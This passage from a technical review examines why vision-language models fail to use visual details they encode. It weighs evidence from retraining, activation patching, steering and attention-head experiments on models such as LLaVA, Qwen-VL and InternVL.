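Even a meaningless string such as "0QK2Z2" more than doubled the score. After this training, Qwen3-VL-2B's written reasoning also changed, and the model matched a "stack of bricks" in one image to a "stack of bricks" in the other.

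However, the training also made the similarity comparison more accurate, and in Qwen3-VL-2B it did so at every layer of the language model. Learning to name the squiggles had apparently made their tokens easier to tell apart. So the experiment is good evidence that names help, but some of the gain may come from better visual tokens rather than a change in readout.

Models can also fail on things that have names. In the comparison by Chandhok and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B got most dog breeds wrong even though the question listed the names and a probe could usually tell the breeds apart. The model may never have learned which visual features go with which name.

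### Yes-or-no questions and forced choices

A model can also have enough evidence to choose between two objects and still answer wrongly when asked about one of them. In a small, informal experiment with 39 images, LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" every time it was asked whether an absent object, such as a lamp, was in the picture. When asked to choose between the absent object and one that was present, such as a dog, it chose correctly for 38 images with the options in one order and 37 in the other.

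A simple model of the decision can produce this pattern. Suppose the image gives each object a score, and the two kinds of question use the scores differently:

yes-or-no question: "yes" if score(lamp) > threshold

forced choice: the object with the higher score

If the dog scores 6, the lamp scores 2 and the threshold is 1, the model answers "yes" for both objects but picks the dog when it has to choose. The scores separate the objects well, and only the threshold is wrong. The tendency to answer "yes" is a kind of prior, but it concerns the form of the answer rather than lamps.

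The visual tokens' states are consistent with this explanation. A method similar to the logit lens ranked the words for objects in the image at a median of 16th out of 32,000. The absent object that the question mentioned ranked 111th, and absent objects that it didn't mention ranked 430th. The question came before the image in this experiment, so its words could influence the visual tokens, which would explain why mentioning an absent object raised its rank.

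This is weak evidence about how often the form of the question causes errors, because it covers only one old model and 13 kinds of object. Saying "yes" every time is also unusually extreme, since the same model wrongly said "No" to a visible chair in the tests by Mann and colleagues. A forced choice is also easier in one important way, because the model needs only strong evidence of a dog to prefer the dog, whereas rejecting the lamp takes evidence that there is no lamp anywhere, including a small one in a corner. Getting the choice right therefore doesn't prove that the tokens hold enough information to answer the yes-or-no question for a small object.

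Forced-choice questions have biases too. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) found that models' multiple-choice answers to visual questions partly follow the options they prefer when given no image. A fairer test would use several question formats for the same objects, include present and absent objects equally often, and measure how well the models' scores separate present from absent objects across all thresholds.

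### Retraining one part at a time

A vision-language model's image encoder and language model first learn from different data, and later training on images paired with questions and answers has to connect them. If few of those questions depend on, say, finding the same point in two photographs, the language model gets little training in using the encoder features that would help with that task.

Fu and colleagues tested this on six tasks that depend mainly on vision. Models often did no better than chance, even though the visual information was still decodable throughout the model. They also trained extra vectors to put in front of the prompt, which is a way of searching for the best possible instruction, but this helped only somewhat.

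Fu and colleagues then retrained the encoder, the connector and the language model separately. Retraining the language model improved performance substantially and did the most to overcome biases in multiple-choice answers and increase attention to the image. They conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret visual representations.

What such an experiment can prove depends on which part changes:

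| Part retrained | What better answers on new images show | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | The language model can use the new tokens | Whether the old tokens lacked the detail or held it in an unusable form |
| Connector only | The encoder's output already held useful detail | Whether the old connector discarded it or made it hard to use |
| Language model only | The visual tokens already held useful detail | Whether the language model could ever use it before |

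The last row is the most informative for separating the two accounts, because the visual tokens entering the language model stay the same, as they did in Kawasaki and colleagues' training experiment. The test images need to be free of shortcuts, because a language model could also learn that certain questions tend to have certain answers.

Comparing the size of the gains from retraining each part is less reliable. The language model usually has many times as many weights as the encoder or connector, so unless the comparison accounts for this, retraining it may produce the largest gain because it can learn the most. A small gain from retraining the encoder also doesn't prove that the encoder kept every detail, because the training may have been too short or the data too narrow to recover the missing details.

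### A new skill or a removed blockage?

A language model can fail to use evidence for two reasons that look the same in its answers. It may have a working procedure that something prevents from running, as when it recognizes the subject too late for the early layers to recall a fact, or it may have no procedure for the task. Retraining can fix both problems, so a better score afterwards doesn't show which one the model had. Both count as readout failures if the visual tokens held the detail, but only the first is likely to improve without training, for example through back-patching or asking the model to name the subject first.

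The failure on squiggles looks more like a missing skill. Reasoning in writing didn't help. Shahgir and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B directly on 1,000 pairs of images with squiggles to match. Its accuracy on new squiggles of the same complexity rose from 28.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, to 98.7%. On simple mazes, which it had never trained on, accuracy rose from 34.2% to 99.4%, and on the most complex mazes from 24.0% to 62.8%. The model can't have memorized names for shapes it had never seen, so Shahgir and colleagues conclude that it learned to compare them visually.

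The results on photographs complicate this. After the same training, accuracy rose by 15.7 points on named parts of objects but by only 5.7 points on unnamed ones. If the model had mainly learned to compare without names, the unnamed parts should have gained at least as much. On faces, however, accuracy rose more for unknown people (19.3 points) than for famous ones (12.7 points). A thousand examples is very little training for a wholly new ability, so the model probably already had many of the skills it needed.

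Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, give a clearer example of training that adds a skill, although their task involves no image at test time. They gave models code that draws rectangles and trapeziums line by line, with the lines in random order, and asked how many of each shape it would draw. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did well when given the finished drawing. They did far worse from the code alone, and no better than similar models never trained on images.

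The researchers then used self-distillation, which trains a model on its own internal states. One copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B received the drawing. A second copy received only the code and learned to reproduce the first copy's states at the last position in every layer. The training included neither the counting question nor the right counts. Afterwards, the second copy usually counted shapes from code better than before, even for drawings with up to eight shapes, although it had trained on at most four. The gains were modest when the prompt already included worked examples.

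The coordinates in the code determine the right answer, so the original model's errors can't come from missing detail. The task required working out from scattered numbers which lines belonged together and what shapes they made, and training gave the model a better way to do this. Counting an animal's legs from the outlines recorded in visual tokens may pose the same kind of problem, but this experiment doesn't test whether a language model can read visual tokens, because the second copy never received any.

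## What does replacing internal states reveal about where the answer is lost?

Activation patching changes a model's internal states while it answers a question, without retraining it. A researcher copies states from one run of the model, the source run, into another, the target run. For example, the model might be asked the colour of a banana in both runs, with a yellow banana in the source image and a blue one in the target image. The researcher picks a layer and some positions, such as the visual tokens or the answer position, and replaces the target run's states there with those from the source run. The remaining layers then run as usual.

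The simplest thing to measure is whether the answer flips. Lietzow and colleagues also measure how far the patch moves the gap between the scores of the two candidate answers:

restoration = (gap after patch − gap in target run) ÷ (gap in source run − gap in target run)

Suppose "yellow" leads "blue" by 4 in the source run and trails it by 2 in the target run. If "yellow" leads by 1 after the patch, the restoration is (1 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2) = 0.5. The patch closed half the gap between the two runs, which was enough to flip the answer to "yellow".

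### Putting a yellow banana's states into a blue banana's run

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched nine of their ten models, using 100 pictures of objects in unusual colours. The source run was on the same object in its usual colour. They patched near the layer where the image's colour typically overtakes the usual one. The table shows how many of the 100 answers flipped from the image's colour to the usual colour:

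| Model | All positions | Visual tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 68 | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| InternVL2-26B | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

Patching only the last position, the usual method for text-only models, flipped between 0% and 1% of the answers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the visual information is spread over many visual tokens, that the text tokens have no causal role, and that the layers they patched affect the decision.

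### What the flips prove

Replacing the states at every position is nearly the same as replacing the image. The layers above the patch use only the states they receive, so if all of those states come from the yellow banana's run, the model must produce the same next word as it did for the yellow banana. This is true at any layer, as long as the two prompts line up token for token. The high flip rates therefore can't show that the patched layer has a special role.

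The near-zero result for the last position also depends on the layer. The model computes its next word from the last position's final state alone, so a patch there in the top layer would always reproduce the source run's word. At the lower layers that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched, the remaining layers could still read "blue" from the visual tokens. The result shows that the answer wasn't settled at those layers, not that last-position patching fails in vision-language models.

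The text tokens face the same competition from an intact image. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removed that competition by inserting text-token states from a run on a real picture into a run on random noise. On questions about position, the right option then ranked highest among the candidates in every patched sample, so the text tokens had picked up enough visual information for the model to answer. In the table, replacing Qwen2-VL-7B's visual tokens flipped 57 answers and replacing its text tokens as well flipped 82, so here too the text tokens had apparently picked up visual information, which helped to preserve the image's colour in about 25 cases.

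A more serious limitation is that the experiment mostly turns right answers into wrong ones. Going by the published rates, each model gave the image's colour for 73 to 91 of the 100 pictures before the patch, which then made most of those answers wrong. The patch couldn't correct the other answers, because a yellow banana's states contain no evidence for blue. For the same reason, unsurprisingly, none of the 900 patched runs flipped from the usual colour to the image's colour, although Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take this as confirmation of a one-way effect.

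If replacing the internal states of the visual tokens turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the model was using those tokens to answer. But this doesn't show whether the tokens held enough detail when the model originally answered wrong.

### A test that tries to rescue wrong answers

A better test would start with a wrong answer and try to correct it. Suppose a model misreads a sign in a blurry picture but reads it correctly in a sharp one. A researcher could copy the sharp picture's visual-token states into the failing run and, in a separate trial, patch only the answer position in a later layer.

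| Visual-token patch | Late answer-position patch | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer becomes right | Answer becomes right | The original tokens lacked the detail or held it too weakly |
| Answer stays wrong | Answer becomes right | Readout failure, if the patch covered all the relevant visual tokens |
| Answer stays wrong | Answer stays wrong | The patches missed the relevant states, or the source run was wrong too |

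The late patch is weak evidence by itself. If it comes late enough, it just copies the finished answer from the source run's state. It becomes informative when better visual tokens fail to correct the same error.

If the image comes before the question, replacing every visual token at the language model's input is the same as showing the model the sharp picture, so this patch always corrects the errors that the sharp picture corrects. To find readout failures, researchers need errors that persist with a sharp picture, plus a source run that gets the answer right for another reason.

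Both runs could use the same picture, with directions on where to look added only to the source run's question. If that corrects the answer, patching the source run's later states into the original run one group at a time could show where the original run went wrong.

Another problem is that enlarging a picture produces more tokens, whereas a blurry picture and a sharp one of the same size produce matching tokens. A sign that covers 3 × 4 tokens covers 9 × 12 after the researcher triples its width and height, and 108 states can't directly replace 12. Averaging each block of nine would give the right number but might erase the relevant detail. Inserting all 108 lengthens the sequence and turns the patch into an ordinary cropping experiment. Ge and colleagues did essentially this by giving the model each extra view as a separate block of tokens.

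Using pictures of the same size avoids the mismatch, but it only tests whether pixels were missing, not whether the object had too few tokens, which was the larger problem for many small objects in Ge and colleagues' experiments.

### Has anyone run the rescue test?

*Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses questions that a model answers correctly from a clean photograph but wrongly from a degraded copy. For the degraded copy, it replaces the states of selected visual tokens with those from the clean photograph, either in the encoder, at the connector, or in the language model, and checks whether the right answer returns.

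The method ranks tokens by how much degrading the image changed them and how strongly those changes affect the right answer's score. It then finds the fewest tokens that achieve half of the full patch's recovery, and the layer at which restoring them stops working. This can show how concentrated the missing detail is and when the model has finished reading it from those tokens. But the researchers caused these errors by degrading the images, so the results don't show how many ordinary errors come from missing detail.

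No published study seems to have run both halves of the test on ordinary errors with an enlarged view as the source.

Genpei Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, patched ordinary failing runs on POPE's yes-or-no questions. In 68% to 91% of the errors, the logit lens ranked the right answer first somewhere in the middle layers. Zhang then took states from a run on a different picture, where the model had answered correctly. Inserting them at any one layer and position corrected 0 of 50 errors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0 of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and at most 1 of 50 in InternVL3-8B. Zhang concludes that the right answer in the middle layers doesn't affect the final one.

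The choice of source pictures makes this conclusion hard to accept. Zhang used only source pictures with the opposite correct answer, to avoid simply copying the right answer across. Suppose a chair is visible and the model wrongly answers "No". The source must then be a picture for which the model correctly answers "No". Copying its states pushes the failing run further toward "No", so we'd expect almost no rescues even if the middle layers mattered a lot. Zhang also patched only one position at a time, which would rarely replace enough visual information.

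The middle-layer signal may not be visual evidence either. It appeared in at least 95% of the wrong "No" answers but in fewer than 5% of the wrong "Yes" answers, so the middle layers might lean towards "yes" whatever the picture shows.

### Steering the model towards the image

Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's states instead of copying states from another run. Since the vector is the same for every picture, it can't carry the information that a particular banana is blue. If steering changes the model's answer from "yellow" to "blue", the colour probably came from the run itself, which would support the readout account.

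Nooralahzadeh and colleagues calculated their vector from 200 examples by subtracting the average state on ordinary pictures from the average on pictures with altered colours. They added a multiple of this vector at every position. They also tried a more selective method based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. With it, they strengthened 50 features associated with altered pictures and weakened 50 associated with ordinary ones.

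On 293 other altered pictures, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Before steering | Fixed vector | Selected features | Largest net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.0% | 87.4% | 88.1% | 6 of 41 |
| InternVL2-8B | 83.6% | 87.0% | 87.4% | 11 of 48 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.4% | 91.8% | 90.4% | 10 of 34 |

The largest gain was 3.8 points, but the models made few errors to begin with, and steering removed between 15% and 29% of them. These figures are probably a little too high because they come from the best of five layers in each model. All the test pictures had unusual colours, so a push away from the usual colour was always in the right direction. The same push might make a model misreport the colour of an ordinary yellow banana.

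The fixed vector worked best at surprisingly early layers. In InternVL2, it raised accuracy by 3.4 points at layer 3 but only 0.3 points at layer 26. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest that early states are easier to change. But steering at layer 3 also changes the visual tokens, so it may strengthen a weak colour signal before later layers use it. If so, the gain is less clear evidence of a late readout failure.

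Li and colleagues steered only the last position, which avoids this problem. They first used patching to find which layers to steer. The source and target runs differed only in whether the model had to use the image or ignore it. The original models rarely managed both, so Li and colleagues fine-tuned six models to do so before patching. Swapping attention outputs at the last position changed the answer within a fairly narrow band of layers. The band was at most 12 layers wide, and its depth varied between models.

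They then learned a direction u at that position and set the state's component along it to a constant c:

new state = old state − (its component along u) + c · u

Setting c to one value favours the image, and setting it to another favours the prior. In the original models, with no instruction in the prompt, setting c this way raised the share of questions that a model got right in both modes from 14.7% to 37.7%. A random direction lowered the share to 5.9%, and fine-tuning reached 52.7%.

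Only the image mode bears directly on why models fail to use visual details, and accuracy there rose from 45.7% to 54.7%. But this measure compares only two answers, so making "yellow" less likely could make "blue" win without any evidence of blue. When the models wrote their own answers, the share they got right in both modes rose from 8.2% to 17.9%. This is better evidence that the models already had the visual details, although some of the gain may come from better answers in the prior mode.

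### Attention heads that carry the prior

Lietzow and colleagues looked for the individual attention heads that make a model answer from its prior. They ran each model twice on the same picture, such as a blue strawberry, and changed only whether the question was about the colour shown or the usual colour. In models that put the image first, the visual tokens are identical in both runs, so the answers must diverge later. That is why patching the last position worked well here, mostly in the second half of the network.

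Only 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads had a strong effect. Switching off the ones that promoted the source run's answer flipped 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture, but flipped only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture itself. On a small set of other unusual scenes, such as a snowplow clearing sand, it flipped 38% to 59% of the answers about what is usual and 4% to 14% of the answers about the picture.

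So these models answer from the image by default and need a small group of heads to answer from the prior. Lietzow and colleagues kept only pictures for which the model answered both questions correctly, so they studied only cases where the prior should override the image. Their results don't show whether the same heads are responsible when a model calls a blue banana yellow.

The missing experiment is to switch off these heads when a model is asked the colour of a blue banana in a picture and wrongly answers "yellow". Removing heads adds no visual detail, so if the answer changed to "blue", that would be strong evidence of prior override. A control would have to check that the model still names the right colour for ordinary bananas.

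Results like these may also not apply to every model. *Gaze Heads* found no comparable set of heads that could steer descriptions in model families whose vision encoder stayed frozen during training.

### Repairing a comparison between two images

In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhaoning Zhang (2026) traced errors in the kind of two-image matching task that Shahgir and colleagues used. The encoder processes each image separately, so the language model has to compare them.

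With exact copies of squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% of questions correctly, while a probe of its internal state at the answer position reached 64%. The gap was about as large for shapes with familiar names, which counts against missing names as the cause. Zhaoning Zhang then removed or amplified the part of the state that the probe used, and the model's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. The state contained information about the right match, but the model's answer didn't depend on the part the probe used.

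The models failed at an earlier stage when matching the same part on different objects, such as the ears of two cats. The visual tokens contained more information about the match than the answer position did. Zhang identified 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B that compare regions across the two images. Shuffling their attention lowered accuracy by 18 to 22 points when matching squiggles but by at most about 3 points when matching parts of different objects, so the models hardly used these heads for the harder comparison.

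Training only the part of these heads that determines where they attend, about 0.02% of each model's parameters, raised accuracy on different objects from 43.0% to 71.2% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 35.4% to 60.5% in InternVL3.5-8B. The encoder didn't change, so the original visual tokens already held much of the information needed. However, training the same number of random heads in the same layers did almost as well, reaching 67.7% and 58.4%, so the experiment is much better evidence of a readout failure than of a failure in these particular heads.

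Copying attention patterns between models gives stronger evidence about the heads. Zhang trained a small set of extra weights across all layers of the language model, then copied only the comparison heads' attention patterns from the trained model into the original one, for the same images. This recovered 35% to 51% of the gain from training in Qwen3-VL-8B and 21% to 30% in InternVL3.5-8B. Copying random heads' patterns recovered between −4% and 7%.

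This experiment is closer to a rescue test than the banana experiment is, because it corrects wrong answers without improving the image. The transplanted patterns may already contain the trained model's choice of match, but the trained model had to make that choice from the same encoder output. The task used clearly marked points and four options, so it's a poor guide to errors on small text.

The same work shows how an intervention can mislead. Completely blocking the comparison heads' attention across the images lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on squiggles by 17.4 points. But in about half of those runs, the size of the model's internal states left its normal range, and in the rest, accuracy fell by only 3.1 points. The blocking experiment alone therefore couldn't separate the heads' role from the effects of disrupting the model. Shuffling the attention kept nearly all the states in the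 normal range, and accuracy there still fell by about 19 points, so the heads do matter.
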